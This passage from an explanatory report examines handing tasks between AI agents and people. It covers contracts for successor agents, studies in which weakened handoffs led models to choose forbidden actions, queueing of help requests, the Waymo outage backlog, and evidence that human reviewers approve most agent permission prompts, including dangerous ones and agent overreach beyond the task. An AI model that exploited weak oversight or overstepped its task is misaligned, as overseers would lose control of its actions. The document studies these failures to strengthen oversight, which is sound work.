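This means σ must work from the current state s, preserve the fixed progress F, and complete the open obligations O. Here F is the chosen invoice and the payment, and O is delivering the receipt.

Deng and colleagues built a system that enforces these conditions in four steps:

1. Software lists the fixed progress and the open obligations in a "contract" before the successor proposes anything. The successor then can't shorten the list by forgetting a task.
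2. The successor plans all the remaining work, on an isolated copy of the environment if one is available.
3. The software compares the whole plan with the contract. If the plan repeats a finished action or misses an obligation, the software rejects it before the successor can change anything in the real environment.
4. The successor carries out the plan. The software counts an obligation as met only when a real tool returns matching evidence, such as a delivery receipt.

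Each part of the system was tested on five benchmarks of tasks such as customer service and office work. GPT-5.4-mini started the tasks, and the stronger GPT-5.5 took over some of them partway through.

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Average success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a contract | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a contract | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
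| With a contract, a complete plan and checks before acting | 70.8% | $38.80 |

Direct takeover was barely better than letting GPT-5.4-mini finish alone, which succeeded 58.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded 69.6% of the time when it did the whole task, and the complete system matched that at about a third of the cost. However, a contract preserves earlier work whether or not it was good, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 started and GPT-5.6 Sol finished, the system fell five points short of Sol working alone.

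In an audit, the contracts were also missing six of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. Later checks caught four of these omissions, but the other two led to false success. Deng and colleagues prove that a plan their system accepts and carries out completes the remaining task, but the proof assumes that the contract is complete and that the checks and receipts are sound.

The system treats an action as finished only if it has a receipt, so it would probably list the timed-out chair payment as open work and let the successor pay again. A report on uncertain actions needs a third category, "outcome unknown", that blocks both repeating the action and relying on it.

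These successors were also agents, and a person won't submit a plan for software to check. But a list of finished, unknown and open steps would probably help an accountant as it helps a model, because neither would have to work out the remaining task from a long history.

### How a ban turns into a suggestion

A report can mention every important fact and still weaken the requirements that follow from them. For example, "Don't pay until the provider confirms" might become "the provider is still confirming the payment, so finance may want to check", which still mentions the confirmation but no longer forbids payment.

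Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, used 1,296 simulated cases to study how a handoff can weaken a requirement. In one example, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the summary needs a security approval that nobody has given. One model call correctly identifies the missing approval, but a second writes a handoff describing the approval as a formality. A third, which doesn't see the original policy, chooses the next action and tries to send the summary.

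The researchers varied how the model wrote the handoff. The table shows how often the condition no longer read as binding and how often the model in the final call chose a forbidden action.

| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept its fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
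| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortened it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the next agent to resolve it | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Repeated shortening weakened more conditions, but leaving the condition for the next agent to resolve caused the most forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues describe how this kind of handoff replaces a named person's duty to approve with a check left to the next agent's discretion. In the chairs example, "finance must lift the ban" would become "check whether it's all right to pay".

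The rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers chose forms of handoff that make weakening likely, and under the policy for the final model call, a caveat alone did not block an action. The tasks were also artificial, with a fixed list of possible actions.

The repairs are more useful for designing a report. The researchers took 64 handoffs, most of them weakened, and restored four fields: the instruction to stop, the condition for continuing, who can resolve it and a safe alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. With every field restored except the instruction to stop, the rate was 7.0%, and the model recognised the ban in only 40.6% of runs. In a separate test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced forbidden actions to zero, whereas adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. A report that gives only the condition, such as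 "the provider hasn't confirmed the payment", is therefore a poor substitute for one that includes the instruction "don't pay".

Telling the final model call to check its authority reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% without changing the handoff. This protects one decision, but the next reader still gets the weakened text. It is safer to copy the ban word for word into every later report until someone with authority lifts it. People might question a word like "formality" more often than these models did, but a busy manager who trusts the report might not question it.

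### How long people need to take over

Most measurements of people taking over from automation come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from an alert or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

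Drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone, and one second less on their second takeover than on their first. They also took longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so a slower takeover isn't necessarily worse.

An average is a poor basis for a deadline because some people need far longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and recommend predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. Drivers given too much time may also become less alert or mistake an early request for a false alarm. Almost all of Zhang and colleagues' studies used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported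 by four vehicle manufacturers.

A person can react quickly without yet being in control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. A manager can likewise open a ticket and click "approve" long before understanding the problem.

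People who only monitor a system can also lose track of what it is doing. Louw, citing Endsley and Kiris (1995), describes this in drivers as the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. Drivers who have stopped attending to the road may be unable to perceive, understand and predict events well enough to take over safely. A manager who delegated the chair order may know even less, because they watched none of the first 11 steps.

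The two situations otherwise differ greatly. A driver already knows how to drive, can see the road and has to act within seconds. The manager has to learn the history of an unfamiliar order, can't see whether a payment is pending and usually has minutes or hours to act. The driving times therefore can't predict how many minutes an office takeover will take.

Laboratory studies of interrupted work are closer to a desk job, but the participants return to their own simple tasks. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing a Procedural Task*, people took 3.7 seconds to resume after long interruptions and 2 seconds after short ones. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, the delay was only about half a second and depended on where in the task the interruption came. The length of the interruption had no significant effect.

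Interruptions did more harm when the task kept changing. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, participants tracked moving dots on a screen. The longer the interruption, the more slowly they resumed and the more dots they lost, and after 30 seconds they did only slightly better than chance. The chair order can also change during a pause, if the payment goes through or the reservation lapses. Whoever takes over the order, or takes it back, needs its current state as well as its history.

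### Returning the task to the agent

Suppose the finance department resolves the payment and wants the agent to finish the order. A safe return has four steps:

1. **Save a checkpoint before the person starts.** The checkpoint records the status of every step, the evidence for it, any pending requests, and the approvals and deadlines that still apply.
2. **Record what the person changed.** For example: "The provider cancelled the first request at 3.10 p.m. We paid €6,000 by bank transfer at 3.25 p.m.", followed by the bank's reference.
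3. **Recheck assumptions and permissions.** The agent compares the checkpoint with the current state of the order and the company's accounts.
4. **Resume at the first unfinished step.** The agent marks step 12 as complete and books the delivery.

The second step is the easiest to neglect. Software can log everything a successor agent does, but it has no such log of an accountant's phone call to the bank. The agent also shouldn't rely only on the accountant's note. KC and Budathoki told successor agents to treat notes as history, verify important claims against the current files and preserve changes that already met the task's requirements. The purchasing agent could likewise look for the transfer in the bank record before it marks the payment as complete.

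| What the checkpoint contains | What may have happened since | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The payment's outcome is unknown | Finance paid by bank transfer | Verify the transfer and cancel any scheduled retry |
| The supplier is holding 30 chairs until 5 p.m. | The reservation lapsed | Confirm the stock before booking the delivery |
| The manager approved one payment of €6,000 | Finance used that approval for the transfer | Ask again before making any other payment |
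| Nobody may pay the supplier | Finance lifted the ban for one transfer | Record who lifted it, why and for which payment |

Permissions need particular care because an old approval can look like a current one, as in Sun and colleagues' handoffs that cited an earlier case or exception. Each approval should therefore state which action it covers and when it expires. Sun and colleagues also recommend recording the reason for any change to an earlier judgement. If the agent is told that finance lifted the ban because the provider had cancelled the first request, it won't treat the change as general permission to pay after a timeout.

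The agent should also discard its old plan. In Deng and colleagues' system, if an action fails after changes to the real environment have begun, the software ends the attempt, and any later attempt needs a new contract based on the current state. Plans also refer to the source of a value instead of copying it. If the delivery booking needs a payment reference, the plan would point to the reference on the latest receipt, so the agent would use the bank transfer's number instead of the cancelled request's.

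## What human help costs when many agents share one person

A manager who runs 20 purchasing agents instead of one has to answer all their requests, and time spent on one agent delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues give two signs that companies already face this problem. Employees at Anthropic have built tools to sort their agents' competing requests. When staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the rules for when its AI customer-service agents call on staff.

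### The separate costs of a request

A notification interrupts the person as soon as it arrives, even if the agent withdraws its question a minute later. Answering takes more of the person's time, and the task loses value while the agent waits. A tired or hurried person may also give a wrong answer.

A single price for human help, such as the $15 in the retry example, hides these differences, and each burden needs a different remedy. A better report reduces the time needed to answer, and a second manager shortens the wait, but each question still interrupts someone.

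Wang and colleagues' model assigns separate costs to interruption, answering and delay, and when an agent should ask for help depends on the interruption cost. In one of their examples, an agent lacks a fact that has a 60% chance of being in the company's records. If the fact is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. A search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and each period of delay costs 1. The person is available in half of the periods. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If an interruption costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three.

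### How waiting grows with load

The delay depends on how busy the person is. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive independently at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and one person deals with them in order. The average time from request to resolution is then

1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

Suppose a manager can resolve four requests an hour, or one every 15 minutes.

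| Requests per hour | Share of the manager's time | Average time to resolution | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour | 3 |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2 hours 30 minutes | 9 |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours | 39 |

In every row, the manager spends an average of 15 minutes on each request, and the rest of the time is waiting. If each agent needs help about once every ten hours, 20 agents send two requests an hour and 36 agents send 3.6. Adding those 16 agents makes the average request take five times as long. At four or more requests an hour, the queue keeps growing.

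When the person is busy, most of the delay caused by a help request falls on other tasks. If requests arrive at rate λ per hour and the person can handle μ per hour, the average number of open requests is λ / (μ − λ), and one extra request adds μ / (μ − λ)² hours of total delay. For a person who can handle four requests an hour, the added delay is one hour when two requests arrive per hour, and half of it falls on the task that needed help. At 3.6 requests per hour, the added delay is 25 hours, of which only 2.5 fall on that task. If delay costs $5 an hour, an agent that considers only its own task will count $12.50 of a $125 cost.

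Automated fallback keeps requests out of the queue. If retries clear about 55% of the 3.6 requests an hour, as in the earlier example, 1.62 an hour remain and the average time falls from 150 minutes to about 25.

The requests that remain after retries are probably harder than the ones retries removed, but that estimate assumes they are not. If they take 20 minutes each instead of 15, the average time to resolution is about 43 minutes. If they take 30, it is about 158 minutes. In that case the retries have mostly removed requests the manager could have answered in a moment, such as "try again", and the manager is still busy for 49 minutes of every hour instead of 54. A company should measure how long people spend on the remaining requests before reducing staff.

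### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

The following example, based on Wang and colleagues' model, shows how an agent with other work to do can be better off asking for help sooner.

Suppose a purchasing agent needs to know the latest acceptable delivery date. There is a 50% chance that the date is in the records, and one search, which costs 0.1, will show whether it is. An interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, and the manager is available in half of the periods. The table shows the expected cost of the task, calculated from the model.

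| Work that doesn't depend on the date | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the manager is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | **3.55** |

The agent should search first if it has no other work, but ask the manager first if it has one period of work left, such as calculating delivery charges. That work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first, because the agent must still do it after a successful search. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because the agent can finish it while the manager answers.

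The better choice for the agent also raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's attention. But this calculation covers only one agent. If several agents choose the same way, each will ask early for its own benefit and delay the others.

### Which question to answer first

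Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score calculated from each task alone, such as one based on urgency, makes it always optimal to answer the highest-scoring question in the queue first.

Their example has three tasks, which could be orders for chairs, desks and lamps. The manager is always available but can answer only one question per period. A single search is enough to show whether the missing fact is in the records.

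| Order | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records hold the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 4 | 75% |
| Desks | 1 | 10% |
| Lamps | 0.5 | 0% |

If only the questions about the chairs and desks are waiting, the manager should answer the one about the chairs first. The expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.135 for starting with the desks, because the chairs are urgent and delaying the desks by one more period does little harm.

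When the lamps join the queue, the manager should start with the desks, at a cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for starting with the chairs. While the manager deals with the desks, the agent buying the chairs can search and will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for the lamps. If the manager starts with the chairs, the desks and the lamps will probably both still need an answer afterwards. Adding the lamps reverses the order of the chairs and desks even though nothing about either has changed, so no fixed pair of scores can give the right order both with and without the lamps.

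### Putting a price on shared attention

Calculating the best plan for the whole group quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations multiplies with every added task. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates Vᵢ, the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The estimated cost of the whole group is

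Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of tasks. Each term in it is the extra cost that two tasks impose on each other by sharing a person. Suppose two tasks can only proceed with the manager's answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent task then waits an extra two periods on average, so the price of sharing is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

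Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the true optimum on 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| The same method without the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

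On average, the policy's costs were 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of this saving comes from planning each task well. Accounting for the price of sharing the person saved only 1.1% on average in these small groups. This saving grew as more tasks competed for the person, reaching 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks.

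The researchers also tested the policies with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that had to choose the cheapest supplier able to meet an unstated delivery limit. A script answered in place of a person. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly, and the pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other policies in one. The price of sharing made a large difference only where the simulated person was available in a quarter of the periods and searches were expensive. It saved 11.2% on average in that setting, because a search that wasn't worth its cost to one agent was worthwhile once it also freed the person for others. The saving varied widely across the setting's ten groups of tasks, but the average was close to the 9.4% the model predicts.

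The policy needs good estimates of how often the person is available and how often searches succeed. When the researchers made it underestimate availability, it did slightly worse than the version that does not account for sharing. Some of the advice does not depend on these estimates. Agents should be able to keep working after they ask a question and to withdraw it if they find the answer themselves, and one program should coordinate the questions of all the agents that share a person.

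### When every agent asks at once

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. A shared outage breaks this assumption, because every agent that uses the failed service needs help at about the same time.

The manager with 20 agents and two requests an hour is busy only half the time, and agents wait 30 minutes on average. If the payment service fails and all 20 agents ask for help at once, the manager needs five hours to answer them at 15 minutes each, and the average wait rises to more than two and a half hours. A staffing plan based on the average workload on an ordinary day would show this manager as having time to spare.

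Retries offer less protection during a shared outage than their average success rate suggests. If an outage affects 20 agents, retries will probably help nearly all of them when the service comes back in time and none when it doesn't, so a 55% success rate across many unrelated faults doesn't mean that retries will help 11 of them.

#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo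 eventually suspended the service.

SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 taxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a local television report, instead gives nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. The television report's description is probably more accurate, since one car could stop several times. People had to move vehicles by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA says that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

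The backlog also affected people trying to reach Waymo. The city's emergency staff called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold.

Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work because cars rarely need help at the same time. Waymo hasn't said how many assistants were on duty during the power cut, and at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

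Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to ask about each dark junction. It also says it has a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Queues for human help form in the same way with language-model agents, although a car waiting in a junction does harm much faster than an unfinished purchase order.

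A harness could apply the same remedy to the purchasing agents. If 20 payments to one service time out within a minute, it could send the manager a single question and pass the answer to every agent. That would settle shared issues, such as whether the service is down and whether the agents should wait, but someone would still have to trace each of the 20 payments to find out whether it went through.

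### How carefully people answer

So far we have assumed that every human answer is correct, however long the queue. The largest body of data on the quality of human answers comes from permission prompts, in which a coding agent asks to run a command or change a file. These prompts differ from requests for help after a failure, but they closely resemble the approval stage of an intervention.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless.

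Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

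Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than they would on their own projects, and those who had seen 50 prompts may already have been quicker or less careful than the others. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

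Developers describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

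Many prompts also give people too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined of trouble with agents and files. In 80 cases, users had switched off the prompts and let the agent do anything. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

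Rules that users write in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond the assigned task. They either reviewed every action, reviewed only those a model had flagged, or set four standing rules beforehand. Salerno and colleagues report that, across 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants who set rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision, and then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The model had flagged all seven overreaching actions, so detection was not the weak point of that method.

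#### Reliance on the agent's own advice

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

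If the purchasing agent writes "The first payment failed. Approve a second payment?", it gives the manager a conclusion that may be false. It might be safer to show the evidence first (one request sent, no reply, outcome unknown), then the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues' review suggests this order but reports no test of it on requests from agents.

They also warn that the problem can get worse with time. As agents take over more of a task, people practise it less and become less able to judge unusual cases. A manager who hasn't traced a missing payment in two years may not remember that a payment can be pending even when the record is empty. Retries make this more likely because they leave the person with fewer, harder cases.

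A company may not notice that its reviewers have stopped reviewing, because approvals still arrive, perhaps faster than before, and the log looks normal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can persist for a long time before a failure reveals it. Past some point, sending reviewers more requests could even make a system less safe. This happened in a simulation in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), although Turan assumed the rate at which reviewers tire and did not measure it.

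### Whether a human check only shifts the blame

A company can add a person to a workflow without giving that person a realistic chance of catching a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users bear almost all of the burden of oversight. Developers tell them to double-check an agent's work but rarely give them the means to do so.

If something then goes wrong, the log will include a human's approval. Suppose "pay again" is the fortieth request of the afternoon, the manager approves it, and the company pays for the chairs twice. The approval didn't prevent the second payment, but it lets the agent's developer blame the manager, who had no practical way to know that the first payment was still in progress.

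Even a weak check has some value when the stakes are high. If there is an even chance that a second €6,000 payment would be a duplicate, the expected loss without a check is €3,000. A manager who caught duplicates as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands would reduce that loss to about €2,590, saving far more than the €15 cost of asking. The check does harm if the company relies on it instead of a safeguard that works better, such as an idempotency key.

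One reply to the objection is that companies should ask people less often and prepare each request better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft argues for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer. Anthropic's figures offer some support. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often and describe a whole approach, so people may give them more thought. But people may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the figures don't prove that people catch more mistakes when reviewing plans.

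Sending fewer requests probably isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. A request also has to give the person the evidence and a real choice, as the usable report on the chair payment does. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, though they don't measure how well these steps work for agents. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have approved only because they were tired of being asked.

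A company could also use Anthropic's method to test whether its human check works. The harness would occasionally send reviewers harmless test requests that they should reject, such as a second payment to a supplier whose first payment is still pending, and record how many they catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of these, their approval of real payments is weak evidence that the payments are safe.
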